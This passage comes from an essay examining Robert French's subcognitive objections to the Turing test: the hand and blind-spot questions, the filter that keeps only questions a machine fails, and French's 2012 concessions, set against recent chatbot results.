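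Passing the test is also weaker evidence about word co-occurrence than it might appear, because OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on people's preferences and on images as well as text. Llama 3.1 405B is a cleaner case because it works only with text, and it did about as well as its human competitors. But it was also trained further to follow instructions, and it needed a human-written persona. Its result shows that a machine without senses can hold a convincing short conversation, but it doesn't show that reading alone was enough.

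### Questions answered with the hands

By 2000 French was arguing that typed questions could reveal facts about a candidate's body as well as its associations. For one question, candidates press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and then try to separate the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. People can't separate their ring fingers. To answer correctly, a machine would need either hands or detailed knowledge of how hand muscles work.

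Another question asks whether holding Coca-Cola in your mouth feels more like cold water poured on your head, a slap on the backside, a foot waking up after being asleep, or a mouthful of cold soup. All the people French asked chose the foot. He also imagined having the candidates put their noses to a mark on the screen, so that the interrogator would know where their eyes were and could flash letters at their blind spots, the places in each eye where the optic nerve leaves no room for vision. Unlike a person, a machine would have no reason to miss those letters.

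French kept these questions out of the subcognitive profile because they test physical traits that have nothing to do with thinking. They aren't equally hard for a machine. The Coca-Cola question depends on an association that text may well contain, since people describe both fizzy drinks and sleeping feet as tingling. The blind-spot test needs control of the candidate's screen and position, which an exchange of messages doesn't provide. A person with their nose against the screen would also struggle to read any small letter.

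The finger question is the strongest of the three, but it works only if the model hasn't seen the answer. French printed the answer in his paper, so it may be in a model's training data. An interrogator would do better to invent a new experiment, for example with an elbow and a door frame. Predicting the result from written descriptions of anatomy might be very hard, although nobody seems to have tested chatbots on a set of such questions. Jones and Bergen's interrogators would have struggled to ask French's version, because its instructions exceed the 300-character limit on each message.

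### Keeping only the questions that machines fail

French and Labiouse proposed a filter in which the interrogator runs a program beforehand and keeps only the questions it gets wrong. They expected this filter to expose even a program much better than PMI-IR, and they say it fails only when no questions are left.

The filter makes the test stricter. Suppose there are 100 questions on a 10-point scale. The machine's answers differ from the polled averages by 1 point on average, and a human candidate's differ by 1.5 points, but the machine is off by 4 points on ten of the questions.

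| Questions used | Machine's average error | Human's average error | French's rule picks as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | the machine |
| The 10 that the machine answered worst | 4.0 | 1.5 | the human |
| The 10 that the human answered worst | 1.0 | 4.5 | the machine |

Catching a machine with questions filtered using its earlier answers does not by itself show that it lacks human experience. Everyone has some odd opinions, and an interrogator who had studied a particular person beforehand could make that person look inhuman by the same method. A fair test needs a control in which the interrogator filters questions against a person in one session, then tests that person against another human in a later one. If she picked out the person she had studied nearly as often as she picked out machines, her filter would mostly be finding individual quirks.

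A machine that failed far more often than people might still have the necessary facts but not apply them. Models usually failed this way on problems like carrying sand in a funnel.

Even with the filter, French's prediction is testable if the list of questions is fixed. The machine might then leave the interrogator with nothing to ask, and French and Labiouse accept that this would count against them. But French also says that the supply of questions is endless. If the interrogator can always write another hundred, no result could refute the claim that some question would expose the machine. The prediction is then also much less interesting, because it leaves open how hard that question would be to find.

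Researchers could measure that difficulty by writing new questions, polling people, and comparing the share of questions a machine fails with the share an ordinary person fails. In 2001 French and Labiouse expected many questions to survive the filter. If the machine failed no more often than a typical person, French's prediction would be wrong for practical purposes, even if an occasional question still exposed the machine.

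### What French conceded in 2012

In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) gave up much of the original argument. Researchers had by then recorded 85 percent of one infant's waking life up to the age of three, and others were wearing devices that recorded their days. French thought it reasonable to assume that a computer with enough such data, along with blogs, social media and Wikipedia, could answer questions about people's reactions, emotions and feelings that it could not have answered ten years earlier. This concession goes further than Turney's claim by allowing that a machine could learn human reactions without living a human life, but it does not extend to learning them from writing alone, since the recordings are not only text.

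French still held that there would "forever remain" questions that exposed a machine. His main example was again the ring fingers. He accepted that someone might have posted the answer online, but said there were thousands of other quirks, such as how long people take to multiply large numbers. A programmer can imitate some of these, as Jones and Bergen did by delaying the replies. French thought it was hopeless to try to rule such questions unfair, and recommended abandoning the test instead of trying to build machines that could pass it. He expected no machine to pass in the foreseeable future. Machines have since passed the short version that Turing described, but nobody has run the "no-holds-barred" version that French had in mind.

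French eventually imagines a computer that admits to being one and asks people not to question it about falling off a bicycle or having pins and needles. It compares itself to a priest who advises couples about marriage after a lifetime of talking to married people. French accepts that such second-hand knowledge can give real insight, which is close to what Turney argued in 2001. But the computer has less to draw on than the priest, who has also had parents, friends and a body.
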